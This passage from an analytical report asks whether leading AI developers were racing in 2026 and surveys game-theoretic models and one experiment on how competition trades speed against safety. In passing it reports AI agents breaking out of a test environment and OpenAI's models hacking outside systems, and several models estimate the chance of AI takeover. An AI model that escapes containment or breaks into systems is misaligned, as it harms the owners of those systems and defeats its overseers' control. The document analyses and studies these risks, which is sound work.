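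An agreed pause would have been step 3, though only for cryptography. The companies' actual response was step 1. It is an odd case for the other half of the judge's question, because the restrictions change what others can use by keeping the findings from everyone, whereas collaboration at step 4 would mean giving each other access. Still, this is the best example of cooperation in the year's record, because two close rivals responded to a specific danger in public and in the same way, when either might have gained from announcing more.

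### Signs of competition

So far, the companies' behaviour shows no sign that the September calls produced a tacit slowdown. By the end of November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each released a model that beat late October's top score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the previous period, and this estimate covers a period that extends into October.

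This doesn't prove that the executives were insincere. Models that came out in November were probably well under way in September, and most of METR's data predates Amodei's essay. A slowdown that began that autumn might not show up until well into 2027. But a judge can record only what has happened, and the companies kept releasing better models at short intervals.

Spending supports the same conclusion. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, over six times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. At the meeting that produced the Accord, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Companies order chips and buildings years ahead, so today's orders are decent evidence of how fast they expect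 to move later. They are weaker evidence of rivalry, because a company with no competitors would also build data centres if demand exceeded what it could supply.

The planned share offerings are harder to interpret. A company that sells shares to the public can raise large sums for computing power, and its shareholders will want growth. Anthropic went ahead with its plans and warned investors in its prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman postponed OpenAI's offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could be a sign of restraint, but it need not slow OpenAI's research if private investors supply the money instead. Basu also notes reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

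Basu also mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the Accord, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People fear that a race will lead to this kind of behavior, but executives also ignore warnings at companies with no close rivals.

Judged by what they let a rival use, American and Chinese developers are clearly competing. The autumn crackdown on copying was meant to take something away from a rival, just as the two governments were opening a dialogue.

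### The record and the verdict

| Date in 2026 | Event | Between whom | Step | Slows a project? | Changes what a rival can use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its unilateral pause commitments | One company | 0 | No; removes a possible brake | No |
| February | New Delhi declaration | 86 countries | 1 | No | No |
| June | Order on early government access to models | Each company and the US government | 0 | No | No |
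| July | *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees of rival companies | 1 | No; asks for tools that could | No |
| September | Calls for a slowdown | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI | 1 | Not yet | No |
| September | Promises to admit outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | 0; could support steps 2 and 3 | No | No |
| September | Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | 1 | No | No |
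| 29 September to 3 December | White House Accord and its deadlines | Six American companies | 1 to 2 | Only if a failed audit can delay a model | No |
| November | Shenzhen talks | United States and China | 1 | No | No |
| 5 December | Joint statement on cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI | 1 | No | Keeps the findings from others |

On a loose reading, anything from step 1 upwards counts as collaboration. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all collaborate with one another by that standard, so there would be no race if they were the only projects close enough to count. But the 2020 question allows a gap of two years, so at least twelve companies count, which makes 66 pairs. Five of the twelve signed the Accord, so it covers ten pairs and leaves 56 uncovered. Moonshot and OpenAI have no known arrangement, and that one pair is enough for a race. On the loose reading, there is no race only if we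 count countries instead of companies and compare the United States and China, whose governments now have a dialogue.

On the middle reading, projects collaborate only if an arrangement slows one of them or gives a rival something to use. No arrangement in the table does either, so none of the 66 pairs is ruled out, including the three among the leaders, and there is a race between companies. A race between countries is less certain, because the projects must also be *competing*. Trump says that America is in a contest with China, but China's government rejects that description, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted it in 2025.

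On a strict reading, only pooled or merged development counts as collaboration, so the verdict is still a race. That verdict wouldn't change even if every developer signed a binding speed limit, which makes the strict reading a poor guide to danger. The loose reading has the opposite fault, because a press release would be enough for any two rivals to stop counting as racing. The middle reading is the best one for the 2020 question, and by that reading the leading AI companies were in a race in December 2026.

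## How the number of teams and the size of the lead affect safety in a simple model

The main reason to care whether AI companies are racing is that a race may make them less careful. The usual argument leaves open how much less careful they would be, and whether two rivals are much safer than five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model gives exact answers, but only for an imaginary race with very simple rules. They republished it in *AI & Society* in 2016, and later researchers have continued to use and criticize it.

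### The rules of the race

There are n teams, each trying to build the first very powerful AI. A team has a capability c, which covers its talent, money and equipment, and it chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome because those teams never finish theirs.

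A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number from 0 to µ, with every value equally likely. Going from no precautions to total safety lowers a team's score by one point, so µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, teams typically differ by several points and skipping precautions seldom changes the winner, but if µ is 0.1, almost any team can win by skipping them.

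Points can be read as time. If total safety would delay a project by a year, a lead of half a point is a lead of six months.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They calculate the equilibrium three times, giving the teams more information each time.

### Nobody knows who is strong

In the first version, no team knows any capability, including its own. This resembles the position of researchers in 2013, who knew what staff and resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work, so they couldn't tell how capable their own teams were.

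All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning safely is worth e more than watching a rival win safely, and the AI is safe with probability s, so the team gains

ε × es/µ

But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. So it loses

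ε × 1/n

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = µ / (en)

with a maximum of 1. For µ = 1.5 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. Five teams choose s = 0.3, and the chance is 70%.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team loses less by cutting corners, while the gain from doing so stays the same. The loss shrinks because a team that wins only one time in five seldom suffers the consequences of its own poor precautions.

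Safety never falls to zero unless µ is zero. *Superintelligence 28 collaboration*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains that a team that took no safety precautions would be trying to take over a world that was worth nothing, and it would often prefer a smaller chance of winning a better one.

### Each team knows its own strength

A team that knows it is strong expects to win, so it has a lot to lose from a dangerous AI. A weak team can win only if everyone else is weak too, and it gambles. In equilibrium a team with capability c chooses

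s = c / (en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, safety is half of capability, so a team at 1.4 chooses 0.7 and a team at 0.4 chooses 0.2.

The most capable team always wins. On average its capability is µn/(n + 1), so as long as no team reaches the maximum, the chance of disaster is

1 − µn / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]

For µ = 1.5 and e = 1, that is 50% with two teams and 75% with five.

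### Everyone knows everyone's strength

In the third version only the lead matters. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then roughly what it would get from winning. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. So it overtakes if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

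The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the second team to overtake:

leader's safety = Δ / e

or total safety if Δ is at least e. Suppose the top two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. The lead is 0.3, so at e = 1 the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. At e = 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6. At e = 0.3 or below, the leader takes every precaution.

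When e = 1, the leader spends exactly the length of its lead on safety. If total safety takes a year, the leader achieves half of it with a six-month lead and a twelfth with a one-month lead.

To get the risk before anyone knows the capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues average over all possible leads. When µ is at least e, the result is

1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)^(n+1) / [e(n + 1)µ^n]

The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so the first two terms equal 1 minus the ratio of the average lead to enmity. The last term corrects for leads larger than e, because any lead beyond e adds no safety. For µ = 1.5 and e = 1, the average lead is half a point with two teams, and the chance of disaster is about 52%. With five teams, the average lead is a quarter of a point and the chance is about 75%.

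| Chance of disaster at µ = 1.5 | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The values of µ and e here are only illustrative, so these percentages aren't estimates of real risk. Comparing them is more useful.

### The clauses of the 2020 definition

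A lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution. With public capabilities and e = 1, the risk rises from 0 with one team to 52% with two, 63% with three, 70% with four and 75% with five. The first rival adds more than twice as much risk as the next three combined. This is a reasonable argument for the 2020 definition's threshold of two projects, although a yes-or-no definition doesn't distinguish a 52% risk from a 75% risk.

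Once the capabilities are public, the number of teams has no further effect on the leader, so fifty teams matter no more than one if they are all equally far behind. The leader's safety depends on its lead relative to how much safety work would slow it down. This supports basing the gap clause's window on how long thorough testing takes. At e = 1, a two-year window is right only if total safety takes two years.

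On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's nearest rivals were at most 37 days behind on Artificial Analysis's index. If total safety took a year, a lead of 37 days would allow a safety level of 0.1 at e = 1. Today's leads are tiny by the model's standard, though nobody knows how long total safety would take, and this race may be far from its finish.

The conduct clause corresponds most closely to enmity. Halving enmity between two teams reduces the risk from 25% to zero when no team knows any team's capability, and from 52% to 30% when every team knows all of them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging.

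Money can do the same job. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the model. Every firm promises beforehand that, if it wins, it will give a share τ of the prize to good causes. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

where d is how bad a firm thinks it is for the prize to go to those causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If two firms at e = 1 pledge half the prize and d is 0, enmity falls to 0.5 and the public-capability risk falls from 52% to 30%. If d is 0.5, the risk falls only to 38%.

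Firms would often want to sign a pledge. Without one, each of the two firms expects a payoff of 0.24, since it wins half the time and the winner's AI is safe 48% of the time. If both pledged everything at d = 0.5, neither would have a reason to cut corners on safety, and each would be sure of getting 0.5. But the winner might not pay, and Bova and colleagues concede that it might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

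A pledge like this wouldn't slow anyone down directly or let a rival use the winner's system, so it wouldn't count as "collaborating" on the middle reading, even though it makes the race in the model much safer. A judge should probably add a third test of whether an arrangement makes losing less bad.

### Why knowing more can be worse

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Weak teams gamble with safety when they know their own capability, but have no reason to if they don't know they are weak.

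Publishing every team's strength can raise or lower the risk. When teams know only their own strength, the danger comes from a weak winner, and a weak team wins only if *all* the teams are weak. When all strengths are public, a second team close behind the first is enough to create danger. As µ grows, weak winners become rare much faster than close races do. At µ = 6, with two teams and e = 1, the risk is about 4% when teams know only their own strength and 16% when they know everyone's. When enmity and µ are both low, publishing can be slightly safer, as in the table's last row.

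The same reasoning explains the one case in which more teams lower the risk. Suppose each team knows only its own strength, e is 0.5 and µ is 5. Going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner is less likely to be weak. At µ = 1.5, the same change raises the chance from 33% to 58%. In this example, extra teams help only once the risk has fallen to about 5%, so this is only a weak argument for adding teams.

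Taken at face value, the result on information is an argument for secrecy. It depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information in risky technology races*, call that rule unrealistic, because research involves luck. In their full paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), two states compete, and a state that is k points ahead after paying for its precautions wins with probability

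1 / (1 + e^(−mk))

where this e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m rises the result approaches the original rule.

When m is low, nobody cuts corners, because doing so hardly improves the odds of winning. In the main example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge until m reaches about 6, where a state that is 0.1 points ahead wins about 65% of the time. So publishing capabilities makes the race safer unless small advantages are fairly decisive. The race is still safest when competitors don't know their own strength, but no serious AI company is likely to go back to that.

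Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the American missile scare of the late 1950s as a case in which secrecy backfired. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The researchers think he hoped the Americans would give up. The Americans couldn't check his claim, believed they were behind and built faster. This fits the prediction that a competitor who thinks it is weak takes risks, but it is a single case, which the researchers chose to illustrate their model.

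AI companies are now somewhere between the private and public cases. Outsiders test every released model within days, but the best internal models stay hidden. It is hard to say how decisive their race is. The leader in public rankings changes every few weeks, which looks like luck. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small advantages to matter more when a new technology improves on an existing one, as most new AI models do.

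### When the losers are dangerous too

The second rule that Emery-Xu and colleagues call unrealistic is that only the winner's precautions matter. This rule already looks wrong for AI, since the companies whose models broke into other people's systems had not won the race.

Suppose instead that the winner's precautions determine a share γ of overall safety and the loser's determine the rest. With two teams, no luck, no knowledge of capabilities and e = 1, equilibrium safety becomes

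s = γµ / 2

At µ = 1.5, the risk is 25%, as before, if only the winner's caution affects it (γ = 1), and 62.5% if both teams' caution matters equally (γ = 0.5). In the second case, each team is less cautious because it bears the full loss of speed from its own caution but controls only half of the result. When enmity is below 1, weak teams also become more careful because their choices matter even if they lose, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this effect is smaller.

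In the model in Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, whether there is a catastrophe depends only on the least careful player. All the players keep their products and compete with them afterwards. Any player more careful than that one gives up power without making the world safer, so in equilibrium all the players are equally reckless. How reckless they are depends only on the player that values winning most.

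In this model, adding a second competitor raises the risk of catastrophe, but adding more can lower it. A little extra power noticeably improves a competitor's odds of winning when there are two competitors, but hardly improves them when there are ten. If the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, the risk is highest with two competitors.

A newer model, also co-written by Polborn, has the opposite result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each firm puts a larger share into speed as the number of firms grows. Past a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took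 part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The finding that a first rival reduces safety is therefore fairly robust, but the effect of adding more rivals depends on details that nobody can check yet. This makes the 2020 definition's threshold of "at least two" seem more reasonable than it did at first.

### Unequal enmity, cheap safety and second thoughts

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity towards every other. If enmities differ and capabilities are public, the leader's own enmity drops out. The algebra is the same, but the leader's safety is now the smallest value of

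gap to a rival / that rival's enmity

among all its rivals. A well-meaning leader thus has to cut corners if someone close behind would hate to lose to it, and the rival that matters need not be second. If one rival is 37 days behind and another 93 days behind, the more distant one sets the leader's safety if its enmity is more than two and a half times as high. An American leader could be under more pressure from a Chinese developer in fourth place than from an American one in second.

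A larger lead may also fail to reduce the risk if the rival is hostile enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that work, a larger lead raised the risk when enmity was high. In the 2013 model, a larger lead never raises the risk, because a losing team can't do anything dangerous.

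Another simplification is that full safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If it lowered the score by half a point, the effect would be the same as doubling µ, and the public-capability risk for two teams at e = 1 would fall from 52% to 30%. But Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* raises the possibility that researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and companies still deploy systems as risky as before. That can't happen in the 2013 model, because every team is building the same AI and can't use the savings to build a more powerful one. The model also assumes that teams know their own safety levels exactly, but a real company could believe its level was 0.9 when it was 0.5.

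In this model, teams choose only once and can't stay out of the race. They can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) classes the model as a static game and develops a different one in which firms adjust their speed over time. Teams also can't add precautions after a frightening test result, which is when a real team would be most likely to do so.

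Being able to stay out of the race matters most when a losing team's system can also cause disaster. In a comment on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whose model lets each side pause, its author told a reader that in this case, if the risk is high enough, pausing is each side's best move whatever the other does. Building a second system would only add a second chance of disaster. So the danger that makes teams more careless when they have to race could persuade them not to race if they can pause.

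## When rival developers slow down: newer models and an experiment

The economists Fudenberg and Koh finished *Cooperating against Catastrophe* twelve days after Amodei's September 2026 essay. They ask when two firms that care only about profit, and can change speed at any moment, would develop AI at a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A firm that runs at full speed for one unit of time gains one point. A safety threshold also rises, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. It stands for the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can cope with. The danger depends on

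D = the leading firm's capability − the safety threshold

If D is zero or less, there is no danger. If D is positive, disaster occurs at a hazard rate λ(D), which stays the same or rises as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, no matter which firm caused it. A leader that pauses above the threshold doesn't become safe at once, because its existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

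Before a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB), with α > β > 0

Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They also prefer profits now to profits later.

A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on both firms' positions. Two tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g, with no danger. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far above it, they would lose too much by waiting, so they race. If one firm is behind, it races until it draws level, while the leader decides how far above the threshold to go before it stops and waits.

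Whether these strategies are stable depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give endless racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the real, changing hazard.

| Effective hazard | Which strategies are stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

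When both firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra 1 − g points per unit of time, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than that, racing is worth more to both than pacing. Threats can't deter either firm from racing, because a firm that races alone earns at least as much as if both raced and faces the same hazard, which depends only on the leader.

At intermediate hazards, each firm would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down itself. If its rival keeps racing, a firm that slows down gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth because its capability falls behind. Each firm therefore does best by matching the other's choice. The outcome depends on what each expects the other to do, and the model doesn't determine which expectations will hold.

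When hazards are high, a leader does better to slow down for a while, even if its rival never will. The short period of safety is worth more than the lost lead, so endless racing is no longer stable.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them. For every dollar of current profit, two tied firms on the threshold can each expect $0.40 from pacing forever and $0.345 from racing forever. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races gets only $0.340 if it slows down until the rival draws level. So it keeps racing, although both firms would be better off if both paced.

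In this model, firms are more careful when AI is more dangerous, much as a high enough q turned Papenhausen's prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Patient firms are also more careful, because the worst hazards come late in the race. Faster safety research discourages racing overall, because although it makes racing less dangerous, it also reduces the extra growth that racing brings, and the second effect is stronger. But if the hazard rises in proportion to D, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

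A leader that follows the pacing strategy lets its rival catch up, so the safest outcome leaves the two firms exactly level. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a long lead makes the leader careful. Two firms that paced without any agreement would also have no arrangement for a judge to record, so the 2020 definition would count them as racing even on the middle reading. Anyone who uses the definition as a warning sign should therefore record how fast the projects are going as well as what they have agreed.

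The model's weakest assumption is that both firms know where the safety threshold is. No company knows that today, and companies that disagree about it could each believe the other was cheating. The threshold's location also matters a great deal, because firms already far above it race even under the pacing strategy.

### What a firm can do before its rival notices

So far each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Suppose instead that a new model stays inside the company for a time L, and only then makes money, creates danger and becomes visible. A firm that secretly goes from speed g to full speed builds up a lead of

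(1 − g) × L

before its rival can react. The rival then races as well, but too late to remove the lead, and the cheat earns higher profits until disaster strikes.

If safety advances at half speed, a delay of three and a half months, like the one with Claude Mythos Preview, would give a firm a lead worth 1.75 months of full-speed progress.

The higher the hazard, the longer the lag that pacing can tolerate, so firms have less need to check on each other. With the numbers from the example and a constant hazard, pacing is unstable however short the lag if the hazard is below 0.5, and stable at any lag if the hazard is 1 or more. Between those values, pacing is stable only if the lag is short enough. The longest tolerable lag is about 0.2 units of time when the hazard is 0.7, and about 0.6 when it is 0.9.

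Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag. That would help only if the findings reached the rival company, but Anthropic withheld from METR's published assessment roughly the evidence a rival would want to see before agreeing to slow down. A more basic problem is that AI systems in this version of the model do no harm until they are deployed, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment.

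*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only once and never restart. If news of a rival's decision travels slowly, endless racing can sustain itself and disaster is certain. If each firm doubts strongly enough that the other is rational, every stable outcome ends in disaster. In a later version, Fudenberg and Koh add that faster news can also have a drawback, because it makes waiting for the rival to stop first more tempting. This drawback matters less for ordinary pauses, which a company can reverse, than for a decision to abandon the field.

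### How much of the speed comes from competition

Fudenberg and Koh show when racing is stable, but not how much faster or more dangerous it would be than a coordinated approach. Gan (2026) gives illustrative numbers for both in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Three labs go through a takeoff that begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. It always devotes 5% to safety research, and its customers use the rest. Its total computing power doubles every six months whatever it chooses.

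Using a dangerous model creates some hazard every month, and training a stronger one adds more with each step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower lab therefore reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but spends longer there.

Besides ordinary impatience, labs have two reasons to hurry. The first is the contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives early. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe would ruin all three labs, so each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

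To compare these forces, Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a lab would accept it. Under a common rule, which sets one research share for everybody to maximise the labs' joint payoff, the answer is the monthly discount rate, r. For N labs choosing separately, it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan sets r at 0.25% and π at one half, and κ comes out at 0.075, so that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Three racing labs then accept a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3%, against 0.25% under the common rule. The contest contributes 7.5 percentage points of the difference and the externality half a point.

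| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
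| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

### Where Gan's numbers come from

None of these figures is an estimate of real risk. Four of the inputs come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offered the numbers "for the sake of example" after saying it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

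In the example, there are three leading companies, and a full-speed takeoff lasts a year and a half and carries a 75% chance that AI takes over irreversibly. The government caps the risk each company may run, as judged by outside assessors, at an average of roughly 1% per month. This cuts the chance of takeover to about 40%. Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that a cap on risk fixes the danger and lets the delay vary, unlike Gan's common rule on computing power, which fixes the dates but not the danger.

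Gan assumed most of the other inputs, including the racing labs' 50% research share, and then chose κ so that three labs would settle on that share. The whole first row of the table is therefore an input, and the model's result is how the other rows compare with it.

A research share of 0.06% is also close to a complete halt. The labs still finish because computing power that doubles every six months grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so even that tiny share eventually becomes enough. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, the labs would take much longer to finish under the same rule. The rule would probably not last 69 months if other countries did not follow it. The AI Futures Project guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The row with a 12-month limit, which still has a 47% chance of catastrophe, is therefore the better guide to what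 the United States could do alone.

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule cuts the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of the earlier 69. The rule allows a research share of 0.72%, which by Gan's formula means a takeoff of about four years.

The contest also matters less in this case. At the 75% starting risk, making the prize independent of speed removes 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. But if the labs first count all the hazard they cause, the contest accounts for only the remaining 39%. At the 25% starting risk, these shares fall to 69% and 20%. Gan's claim that the contest supplies most of the pressure therefore depends on a high starting risk and on which of the two forces one removes first.

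Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, according to Gan. Those figures aren't directly comparable, because the surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff. But no value of κ fits a starting risk below about 12%, because impatience and the externality alone would push the labs past a 50% research share. The model fails in a similar way when a full-speed takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, and short takeoffs are the ones people worry about most.

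### More labs, open research and restraint by one lab

A lone lab in Gan's model would behave exactly as the common rule requires, because it bears all of its own hazard. Its risk would be 6%. The first rival adds 47 percentage points, the second adds 22 and the third adds 6. The first rival also adds the most risk in the 2013 model.

These figures assume that the industry's total hazard doesn't rise just because there are more labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard, labs may slow down in response to extra rivals, but the total risk still rises with every lab up to five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more firms mean more danger, though firms in their model share a fixed pool of resources, while each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computers. Because the models differ in this way, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone, although Polborn's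 earlier model gives the opposite result.

In the model, labs would slow down to the pace of the common rule, without anyone ordering them to, if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's work would also advance everyone's AI and add to a single shared hazard, so each lab would weigh the whole danger against its own gain.

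Real publication differs from this because a lab can publish six months late and keep a six-month head start, or publish some findings while hiding the best ones. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too. Publishing a model's weights, as Moonshot does, doesn't reveal everything its developers learned in making it. The result explains why secrecy intensifies a race, but it is weak support for telling today's companies to publish everything.

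Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. A small cut by one lab would hardly affect the others.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. The Accord's checks leave every company free to choose its speed, so they don't change what a company gains by hurrying. They might lead to more safety work, though. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further, but the companies would respond to the lower danger by putting the other 75% of their computing power into capability research. If they used 25% for safety and also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

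A drop of 21 percentage points would still be a very large benefit, and the Accord doesn't require anything close to 25%. Gan doesn't model the audits either, so the paper can't show whether they would catch a dangerous model. The paper is right on a narrower point, that writing the Accord's four layers into law would make them binding without making anybody slow down.

### An experiment with 338 people

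Both models assume that firms calculate their best move. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people play such a race for money.

The game grew out of an earlier model. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of working out the best strategy. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one but may suffer a setback, with probability p, that wipes out its gains. When the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if

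p > 1 − 1/s

But unsafe developers also win the whole prize whenever they meet safe ones, so safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, these cutoffs are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, all developers take risks and are better off for it, so a rule against it would only destroy value. Between 33% and 78%, they still take risks, although all of them would be better off if they all developed safely, so regulation helps. Above 78%, they develop safely without regulation. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) likewise warns that punishing all unsafe behaviour can hold back useful innovation. These conclusions fit setbacks that mostly hurt the developers, but they are a poor guide to catastrophes that kill bystanders, because the model doesn't count bystanders' losses.

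In the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. Each round, both players chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also paid more right away. After each round they saw what the other had done. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

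A player's risk of a setback rose in proportion to how often they had made unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only a player who won or tied could suffer the setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race.

The researchers recruited 471 people and included 338 in their main analysis. The table shows the average points earned if both players always made the same kind of move, and how often participants actually chose unsafe moves.

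| Maximum risk | Prediction of the 2019 model | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe moves by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unsafe, and better for everyone | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | Unsafe, but worse for everyone | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | Safe | 59 | 7 | 56% |

The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it didn't.

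People did take more risks in the 10% group. But the researchers added that group later, after the first results surprised them, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the analysis controlled for nationality and other differences between participants, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant. So the experiment offers only weak evidence that people respond to the size of the risk.

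After their hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rival. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. People who began with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe moves later.

The evidence for the role of falling behind is much weaker, even though the paper's title emphasizes it. Being behind was associated with more unsafe moves mainly when both players had just played safe, and this association was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe move while their rival played safe, those who were *ahead* were, if anything, more likely to make another.

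Even the copying result needs caution. In a separate analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, the effect of the rival's last move was smaller and just missed statistical significance. The researchers also warn that these patterns don't prove that one player's move caused the other's. They are worth testing in another experiment, which should register them as hypotheses in advance.

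### Where the three studies agree and conflict

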